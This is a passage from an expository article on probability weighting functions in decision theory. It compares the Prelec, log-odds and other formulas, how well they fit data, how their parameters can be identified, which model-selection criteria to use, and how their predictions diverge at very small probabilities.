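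Studies comparing gains and losses have also found a difference in only one of the two properties, but not always the same one. Abdellaoui and colleagues report that a 2005 study by Abdellaoui, Frank Vossmann and Weber found similar curvature for gains and losses but higher elevation for losses. In their own analysis of 61 students in Paris, they found a significant difference in curvature but not in elevation.

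A more basic objection to the psychological reading is that a flat curve may come from the difficulty of processing a gamble, whatever the person's attitude to risk. Ryan Oprea reported in 2024 that people showed the same insensitivity to probabilities when he removed the risk but kept the problem equally complicated. Oprea and Ferdinand Vieider also found that the insensitivity disappeared when people could sample outcomes from gambles whose probabilities they already knew.

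Theories of noisy perception express this idea mathematically. In these theories, the mind represents a probability imprecisely and combines that representation with prior expectations, which can pull the estimate away from the stated number. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025) compares a flexible Bayesian model of this kind with the Prelec and log-odds forms on people's choices under risk. The Bayesian model fitted best, even after a penalty for its additional parameters.

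This is evidence that the standard formulas miss something, but it does not justify returning to the one-parameter forms. Discriminability also remains a usable concept, though it now describes how precisely someone represents a probability. The evidence is a bigger problem for researchers who want to treat γ as a fixed trait, since people may become more sensitive to probabilities when an experiment presents them more clearly.

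### A formula that fixes the crossing point

Abdellaoui and colleagues proposed a different formula to separate curvature from elevation more cleanly. Their constant relative sensitivity form joins two power functions:

w(p) = δ^(1−γ) p^γ, for p ≤ δ,

w(p) = 1 − (1−δ)^(1−γ) (1−p)^γ, for p > δ.

Here δ, unlike the δ in the log-odds form, is the probability at which the curve crosses the diagonal, and γ is the slope at that point. The two pieces meet there with the same height and slope. When γ is below 1, the curve is concave before the crossing and convex after it. Changing γ makes the curve bend more or less but leaves the crossing where it is, while raising δ raises the whole curve between 0 and 1.

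In the log-odds form with δ at 0.77, raising γ from 0.44 to 0.8 moves the crossing point from 0.39 to 0.21. The new formula keeps the crossing point fixed, but with δ at 0.28, raising γ from 0.53 to 0.8 increases the weight of an even chance from 0.41 to 0.46. Which formula separates curvature from elevation more cleanly therefore depends on whether elevation means the crossing point or the weight of an even chance.

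Abdellaoui and colleagues fitted their formula to weights from an earlier experiment for five probabilities, from 5% to 95%. The median estimates were δ = 0.28 and γ = 0.53 for gains, and δ = 0.35 and γ = 0.58 for losses. The middle half of the students had crossing points from 0.15 to 0.51 for gains and from 0.10 to 0.63 for losses. These ranges are hard to reconcile with a formula that fixes everyone's crossing point at 0.37, although some of the spread must be measurement error.

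Abdellaoui and colleagues compared their new formula only with a straight line that jumps at 0 and 1, so these data do not show that researchers should replace the log-odds or Prelec form with it. The straight line fitted better for 43 of the 61 students when the outcomes were gains, while the new formula fitted better for 39 when they were losses. The difference in fit was not statistically significant for most students.

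The new formula also has a drawback at small probabilities. Below the crossing it is a power function, so halving a probability always multiplies its weight by the same factor, about 0.69 when γ is 0.53. Unlike Prelec's formula, it therefore cannot produce a common-ratio effect among gambles whose probabilities all lie below the crossing.

### What 812 estimates show

The broadest evidence comes from *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025), which collected 812 sets of estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. More than half of the estimates come from pooled data, and the rest are means or medians of individual estimates.

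| Formula | Number of estimates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky-Kahneman | 281 | 34.6% |
| Two-parameter Prelec | 219 | 27.0% |
| Linear in log odds | 199 | 24.5% |
| One-parameter Prelec | 102 | 12.6% |
| Power function | 10 | 1.2% |
| Gul's disappointment-aversion form | 1 | 0.1% |

Almost half of the estimates use one of the two one-parameter forms that Gonzalez and Wu rejected for most of their subjects, so they give no separate information about elevation. The estimates show which formulas researchers have used, but wide use of a formula is not evidence that it fits well.

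To combine the rest, Imai and colleagues used the log-odds parameters as a common scale. They treated the curvature parameters of all the main formulas as equivalent, including c in the Tversky-Kahneman form. For the two-parameter Prelec form, they took 1/β as the equivalent of δ. Their statistical model gave more weight to more precise estimates and allowed for correlations between the parameters.

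The mean sensitivity was 0.68 (95% credible interval 0.66 to 0.70), and the mean elevation was 0.98 (0.95 to 1.02). About 7.7% of the raw sensitivity estimates exceeded 1, which implies an S-shaped curve, but these tended to be imprecise. After adjusting for this imprecision, Imai and colleagues estimated a 99.2% probability that the true sensitivity in a new study would be below 1.

The average elevation is harder to interpret. Imai and colleagues take it to mean that people are neither optimistic nor pessimistic overall. But the conversion between the two formulas is rough, because at an elevation of 1 the log-odds curve crosses the diagonal at 0.5 and Prelec's crosses it at 0.37. With the average curvature and elevation, the log-odds curve crosses at 0.48 and gives a probability of 0.5 a weight of 0.495, while Prelec's crosses at 0.34 and gives the same probability a weight of 0.451.

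Gonzalez and Wu's median curve shows the same problem. A Prelec curve with the same weights at 10% and 90% has a 1/β of about 0.96, whereas the log-odds δ is 0.77. We therefore cannot tell from the pooled mean of 0.98 where the typical curve crosses the diagonal. An average near 1 also doesn't show that individuals are close to 1, so it doesn't justify fixing their elevation in advance.

The meta-analysis provides better evidence that sensitivity and elevation measure different things. Across 429 estimates that included both parameters, their correlation was only 0.07 and not statistically significant. In studies that measured sensitivity for both gains and losses, the two had a correlation of 0.46, perhaps partly because those studies used the same methods for each. The corresponding correlation for elevation was 0.10, again not significant.

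That last result suggests that attractiveness is not a general liking for gambling. If it were, groups with a high δ for gains should have had a low δ for losses, because a high δ for losses gives more weight to the loss and makes the gamble less appealing. The data show no such relationship. They fit Gonzalez and Wu's narrower idea better, that people find particular kinds of chance attractive. However, these are correlations between groups, and individuals within a group could show a different pattern.

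Imai and colleagues coded the formula, the type of reward, the subjects, the continent and many other characteristics, but these explained only 21.5% of the variation between studies in sensitivity and 20.9% in elevation. In a later version, *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters* (2025), they describe this variation as "vast".

The method of asking questions was the best predictor of sensitivity. Reported sensitivity was 0.17 lower in studies that used lists to find certainty equivalents than in studies that used single choices between two options. It was 0.09 lower than in the single-choice studies when certainty equivalents were narrowed down by repeated bisection. Gonzalez and Wu's menus resemble the lists, which may help explain why their median γ of 0.44 is so far below the average of 0.68. Sensitivity was also 0.11 lower in studies that used hypothetical money and 0.08 lower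 in those that used the one-parameter Prelec form.

Researchers may choose different methods for different subjects and gambles, so these comparisons do not establish cause. But Imai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Ranoua Bouchouicha and others presented identical choices singly and in lists. Its results support a causal effect of the format on sensitivity. For elevation, the intervals for every method include zero, although Imai and colleagues say in their introduction that lists raise the curve and direct pricing lowers it.

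A second parameter cannot correct for these effects. A γ estimated from certainty equivalents may not give the right weights for single choices, even if the formula is the same. Fitting δ separately removes one arbitrary restriction on the curve but makes the parameters harder to estimate, partly because changes in elevation can resemble changes in the exponent of the value function.

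## Fitting a formula to choices and comparing the results

To fit a weighting formula, a researcher first chooses the gambles, because some sets do not provide enough information to estimate the parameters, however many people answer. The researcher then chooses a value function and a model of people's errors, estimates the parameters, checks them, and compares the results with those from rival formulas.

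### What simple prospects can reveal

Take a person with the value function x^σ and Prelec's two-parameter weighting function. If C is the certainty equivalent of a chance p of winning x, then C^σ = w(p)x^σ. Taking logarithms twice gives

ln(−ln(C/x)) = ln(β/σ) + α ln(−ln p).

This is a straight line with slope α. Its intercept gives the ratio β/σ, but neither β nor σ alone.

These are the median certainty equivalents of the ten students in Gonzalez and Wu's 1999 experiment for gambles that paid either $100 or nothing. The last column comes from fitting the line by ordinary least squares.

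| Chance of $100 | Median answer | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 | $6 |
| 5% | $10 | $10 |
| 10% | $15 | $12 |
| 25% | $21 | $19 |
| 40% | $19 | $24 |
| 50% | $23 | $28 |
| 60% | $35 | $33 |
| 75% | $31 | $42 |
| 90% | $63 | $56 |
| 95% | $58 | $66 |
| 99% | $84.50 | $81 |

The fit gives α = 0.42 and β/σ = 1.47. One person who matches these estimates has β = 1 and σ = 0.68, and gives an even chance a weight of 0.42. Another has β = 1.47 and σ = 1, and so values money linearly but gives an even chance a weight of only 0.28. Both would put the same price on every simple prospect, so a researcher could never distinguish them by collecting more data of this kind.

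For simple prospects, a weighting function w with value exponent σ always makes the same predictions as w^(1/σ) with linear value, so choices between such prospects cannot identify w and σ separately. The one-parameter Prelec form hides this problem because fixing β at 1 forces σ to be 0.68. The log-odds form also returns separate estimates of δ and σ, but only because it excludes w^(1/σ), not because the data distinguish the two functions.

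The fitted line misses by $11 at 75%. Part of that is noise, since the median answer drops as the chance rises from 60% to 75%, which no increasing weighting function can reproduce. Leaving out just the gamble with a 99% chance lowers α from 0.42 to 0.37, because taking logarithms twice magnifies errors near the top of the scale. An error of $1 moves the transformed answer about two and a half times as far at $84.50 as at $35. Least squares on the dollar amounts would weight the same answers differently.

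### Adding a second prize

Gambles with two positive prizes can separate β from σ, because the lower prize gets the weight 1 − w(p). The person with β = 1 and σ = 0.68 values an equal chance of $100 or $50 at about $69.90, while the person with β = 1.47 and σ = 1 values it at about $64.20.

A gap of $5.70 is hard to detect in noisy answers. Gonzalez and Wu's 165 gambles included some with two positive prizes, yet the estimates of δ and the value exponent had a correlation of −0.98, because a higher weighting curve with a lower exponent predicts almost the same answers as a lower curve with a higher exponent. At that correlation, the standard error of either parameter is about five times what it would be if the other were known.

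The gambles also need to cover a wide range of probabilities and prizes. In *Theory as Data Compression*, Cueva (2026) used two models to simulate certainty equivalents for 50 gambles. One model had a curved value function and no probability weighting, and the other had a linear value function and Prelec's one-parameter weighting function. When the probabilities ran from 10% to 90% and the prizes varied widely, standard methods identified the model that had generated the data at least 97% of the time.

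In another design, the probabilities lay between 32% and 42%, close to the point where Prelec's one-parameter curve crosses the diagonal for every α. Cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest, identified the weighting model in only 49% of the data sets that model had generated. Researchers can run such a simulation before recruiting participants, by generating answers from known parameters and checking whether the planned fit recovers them.

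### Measuring the weights separately

Another way round the problem is to measure weights without estimating a whole value function. Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2009), in *The Midweight Method to Measure Attitudes towards Risk and Ambiguity*, first found an amount halfway in value between two others. They asked what prize x₁ would make a 25% chance of x₁, and otherwise €30, as good as a 25% chance of €60, and otherwise €40. They then repeated the question with x₁ in place of €60 to find a larger prize, x₂. The increases from €60 to x₁ and from x₁ to x₂ each make up for the same €10 cut in the lower prize, so x₁ is halfway in value between €60 and x₂. The median answers were €92.25 for x₁ and €123 for x₂.

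The next question offered a choice between x₁ for sure and a gamble that paid x₂ with probability p and €60 otherwise. Because x₁ is halfway in value between €60 and x₂, a person who finds the two options equally good must give p a weight of one half. Similar questions gave the probabilities with weights of 1/8, 1/4, 3/4 and 7/8.

Van de Kuilen and Wakker tested 78 students in Amsterdam and dropped 14 for erratic or mechanical answers. Most of the remaining 64 had convex weighting curves, which underweight nearly every probability. The median student gave a weight of one half to a 62% chance and a weight of one quarter to a 43% chance.

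Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2011) fitted five formulas to each student's five weights and reported the results in the published study's appendix, *Electronic Companion to The Midweight Method to Measure Attitudes toward Risk*. The average sum of squared errors was 0.015 for the log-odds form, 0.016 for the two-parameter Prelec form, 0.056 for the Tversky-Kahneman form and 0.117 for the one-parameter Prelec form. The one-parameter Prelec form had a large error because, for any positive α, it gives every probability above 1/e (about 0.37) a weight above 1/e, so it cannot give a 43% chance a weight of 0.25.

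The median estimate of α was still 0.59, a typical value. A researcher who had fitted only this formula would have reported an inverse-S curve for students whose curves were mostly convex.

The appendix also illustrates that the separate medians of α and β may not give a curve that fits the median weights well. Its power function has a smaller squared error against those weights (0.0019) than its two-parameter Prelec curve (0.0022). Fitting both directly to the median weights could not produce that order, because the power function is Prelec's form with α = 1. The published errors match curves drawn from the median of each parameter. A Prelec curve with α = 1.05 and β = 1.55 has an error of only about 0.0009.

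These data are unusual, as most studies find more inverse-S curves. The method also bases later questions on earlier answers, so errors in early answers affect later ones. The case against the one-parameter form is still strong for this group, because the misfit is large and comes from the fixed crossing point.

### The error model and the value function

People often change their minds when they see the same pair of gambles twice. Most of the earlier experiments that Stott collected found reversals in 10% to 30% of repeated choices. Fitting a formula to choices therefore requires a rule for how often a person picks the gamble with the lower value under the theory.

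The logit rule makes the probability of choosing the first gamble

1 / (1 + exp(−ε(V₁ − V₂))),

where V₁ and V₂ are the gambles' values and a larger ε means fewer errors. The probit rule is similar but uses the normal distribution. Luce's rule depends on the ratio of the values instead of their difference. The constant-error rule assumes that people make mistakes equally often in every choice. That is implausible, because choosing between a 40% chance of £40 and a 50% chance of £30 is much harder than choosing between a 5% chance of £40 and a 95% chance of £30.

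The choice rule can even appear to solve the identification problem. Raising w and v to the same power leaves a person's ranking of simple prospects unchanged, but it changes the differences between the prospects' values, which logit uses to predict choices. A logit fit may therefore return an estimate of β that reflects only the assumed pattern of errors. Under Luce's rule, ε absorbs the power, so β stays unidentified.

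Stott combined eight value functions, eight weighting functions and four error rules into 256 models to test how much the choice of each component matters. He fitted every model to the choices of 96 people at the University of Warwick, who each picked one gamble from each of 90 pairs. The stated prizes went up to £40,000, but participants played one choice for real with prizes scaled down to at most £5. Stott estimated each person's parameters separately by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed choices most probable. He then ranked the models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which combines a measure of fit with a fixed penalty for each parameter.

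| Weighting formula | Average rank, all models | Average rank, better components only |
|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter Prelec | 106.2 | 75.5 |
| Linear in log odds | 114.4 | 79.3 |
| Tversky-Kahneman | 120.4 | 74.8 |
| One-parameter Prelec | 122.5 | 66.0 |

Lower ranks are better. The one-parameter Prelec form came last of these four across all the models, but first when Stott kept only the value functions, weighting functions and error rules that did better than average. The second Prelec parameter could make up for a linear or quadratic value function that described poorly how people value money, but with a better value function it seldom improved the fit enough to offset the penalty for an extra parameter.

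The best single model combined a power value function, the one-parameter Prelec form and the logit rule, with an average rank of 48.9. Replacing the one-parameter Prelec form with the two-parameter version gave an average rank of 53.8, which was not significantly worse. Replacing it with the log-odds form gave 57.6, which was significantly worse.

Stott's ranking seems to contradict Gonzalez and Wu, who rejected the one-parameter forms for most of their students. But Stott's median α was 0.94, and a Prelec curve with that value stays within 0.02 of the diagonal. The probabilities also ran only from 10% to 90%. When curves are nearly straight and the data leave out extreme probabilities, a second parameter can't improve the fit much. Stott's ranking is good evidence that the value function and error rule affect the comparison, but weaker evidence for one-parameter formulas in general.

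Gambles chosen to expose the differences between the formulas should give a clearer answer. In 2013 Daniel Cavagnaro, Mark Pitt, Richard Gonzalez and Jay Myung used a computer to select each question based on the person's earlier answers. Such a program updates the probability of each formula after every choice, then looks for gambles on which the predictions of the remaining formulas differ most. In simulations the method reliably identified the formula that had generated the choices. Among real participants the best formula varied from person to person, but it was most often the two-parameter Prelec or log-odds form.

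### Counting flexibility properly

AIC treats two models with the same number of parameters as equally flexible. Cueva shows that this can lead to the wrong choice. One simulation compared expected utility, with a two-parameter utility function, to a model that combined linear value with the two-parameter Prelec form. Changes in Prelec's α and β produce very different patterns of answers, while the two utility parameters have overlapping effects. When expected utility had generated the data, AIC chose it only 48% of the time, because the Prelec model could often fit the noise better.

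Cueva's alternative is minimum description length, which treats a model as a way of compressing data. Its score is the negative log-likelihood plus a penalty for flexibility. To calculate the penalty, one adds up the best likelihoods the model could achieve for every possible data set and takes the logarithm of the sum. A model that could fit almost anything therefore gets a large penalty. The penalties here were 1.88 for expected utility and 5.12 for the Prelec model. Whichever model had generated the data, the method identified it 99% of the time.

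Cueva then reanalyzed certainty equivalents from 179 people in Zurich, who had each valued 50 gambles. The number of people whose valuations require a second weighting parameter depends heavily on the criterion used.

| Criterion | People assigned a model with β free | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum description length | 72 | 40% |
| Bayesian information criterion | 116 | 65% |
| Cross-validation | 131 | 73% |
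| AIC | 136 | 76% |

Minimum description length most often chose the one-parameter Prelec form with linear value, for 86 people. Part of the reason may be that a free β can mimic the effect of a curved value function, so the other criteria may not be detecting elevation alone. The penalty also depends on the range of parameter values allowed and on a minimum noise level set by the researcher. All of Cueva's weighting models use Prelec's formula, so the results don't show whether the log-odds form is better.

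Even a heavy penalty for complexity does not always favor simple formulas. In *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested a Bayesian model of noisy perception without imposing a formula on the precision of the mental signal or the prior expectations. The model outperformed the Prelec and log-odds forms on about 187,000 choices by 153 people, including when tested on choices left out of the fit. It also outperformed a bounded version of the log-odds model on the prices that 75 people put on gambles.

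The extra freedom has drawbacks. In a related task, where people judged the proportion of colored dots, Tong and colleagues counted up to 403 parameters per person. That is an upper limit, because their method forces neighboring values to be similar. Even so, the choice data included more than 1,200 decisions per person, compared with 90 in Stott's experiment. The model also has no single number for curvature or elevation to compare across people, and its predictions for probabilities outside the data depend on how the researcher smooths the curve.

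They also found that when 26 people judged dot proportions that clustered around two values, their estimates moved towards both clusters. If stated probabilities work the same way, the set of probabilities in an experiment could change the weighting curve that the researcher measures.

### Beyond the range of the data

Two formulas can give similar weights at the probabilities where there are data and very different weights elsewhere. A log-odds curve with γ = 0.652 and δ = 0.915 matches the one-parameter Prelec curve with α = 0.65 at probabilities of 10% and 90%.

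| Probability | Log-odds weight | Prelec weight | Prelec ÷ log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.478 | 0.455 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.044 | 0.067 | 1.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 3.0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00011 | 0.0040 | 36 |

With the value function x^0.88, the two curves' predicted prices for an even chance of $100 differ by about $2.40, which would be hard to detect. For a one-in-a-million chance of $1 million, the log-odds curve predicts a price of about $32 and the Prelec curve about $1,900.

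Refitting the parameters cannot remove this difference. At small probabilities, the log-odds weight is close to δp^γ, and the Tversky-Kahneman weight is close to p^c. Prelec's weight, with α below 1, shrinks more slowly than any positive power of p. If t = −ln p, then p^k is exp(−kt) and Prelec's weight is exp(−βt^α). Since t^α grows more slowly than t, the ratio of Prelec's weight to p^k grows without limit as p approaches 0, for every positive k.

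This slow decline is a problem when rare prizes are very large. The St. Petersburg gamble pays $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8 and so on. With a value function x^σ, the gamble has a finite value under the log-odds form if σ is below γ, but an infinite value under Prelec's form with α below 1, for every positive σ.

Few data could show which curve is more accurate. The smallest probability was 1% in Gonzalez and Wu's study and 10% in Stott's. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, 72% of people preferred a 0.1% chance of winning 5,000 Israeli pounds to 5 pounds for sure. In another question, 73% preferred a 0.1% chance of 6,000 pounds to a 0.2% chance of 3,000. With the value function x^0.88, both matched curves predict both majority choices, so these answers can't be used to choose between them.

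Kahneman and Tversky also thought that people either ignore highly unlikely events or overweight them. If so, a smooth average curve could describe neither group. Asking the same people to price chances of one in a thousand, one in ten thousand and one in a million would be far more useful than another precise fit between 10% and 90%.

### Matching the formula to the purpose

The choice depends on what the researcher wants to learn, but some of the gambles should have two positive prizes unless the researcher measures the value function separately.

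| Purpose | Formula | Reason | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a group average | One-parameter Prelec | It often fits medians well, and it increases for every permitted α | Free β and see whether the crossing point moves far from 0.37 |
| Comparing individuals | Linear in log odds or two-parameter Prelec | People differ in elevation as well as curvature | Simulate the design, and report the correlation between elevation and the value exponent |
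| Testing an axiom | The formula that the axiom implies, such as two-parameter Prelec for compound invariance | A failure then counts against a stated assumption about preferences | Test the indifferences directly, since a good fit can hide violations |
| Predicting choices at very small probabilities | Both two-parameter formulas, fitted to the same data | Their predictions can differ by a factor of 36 or more | Collect choices at those probabilities, or report the whole range of predictions |
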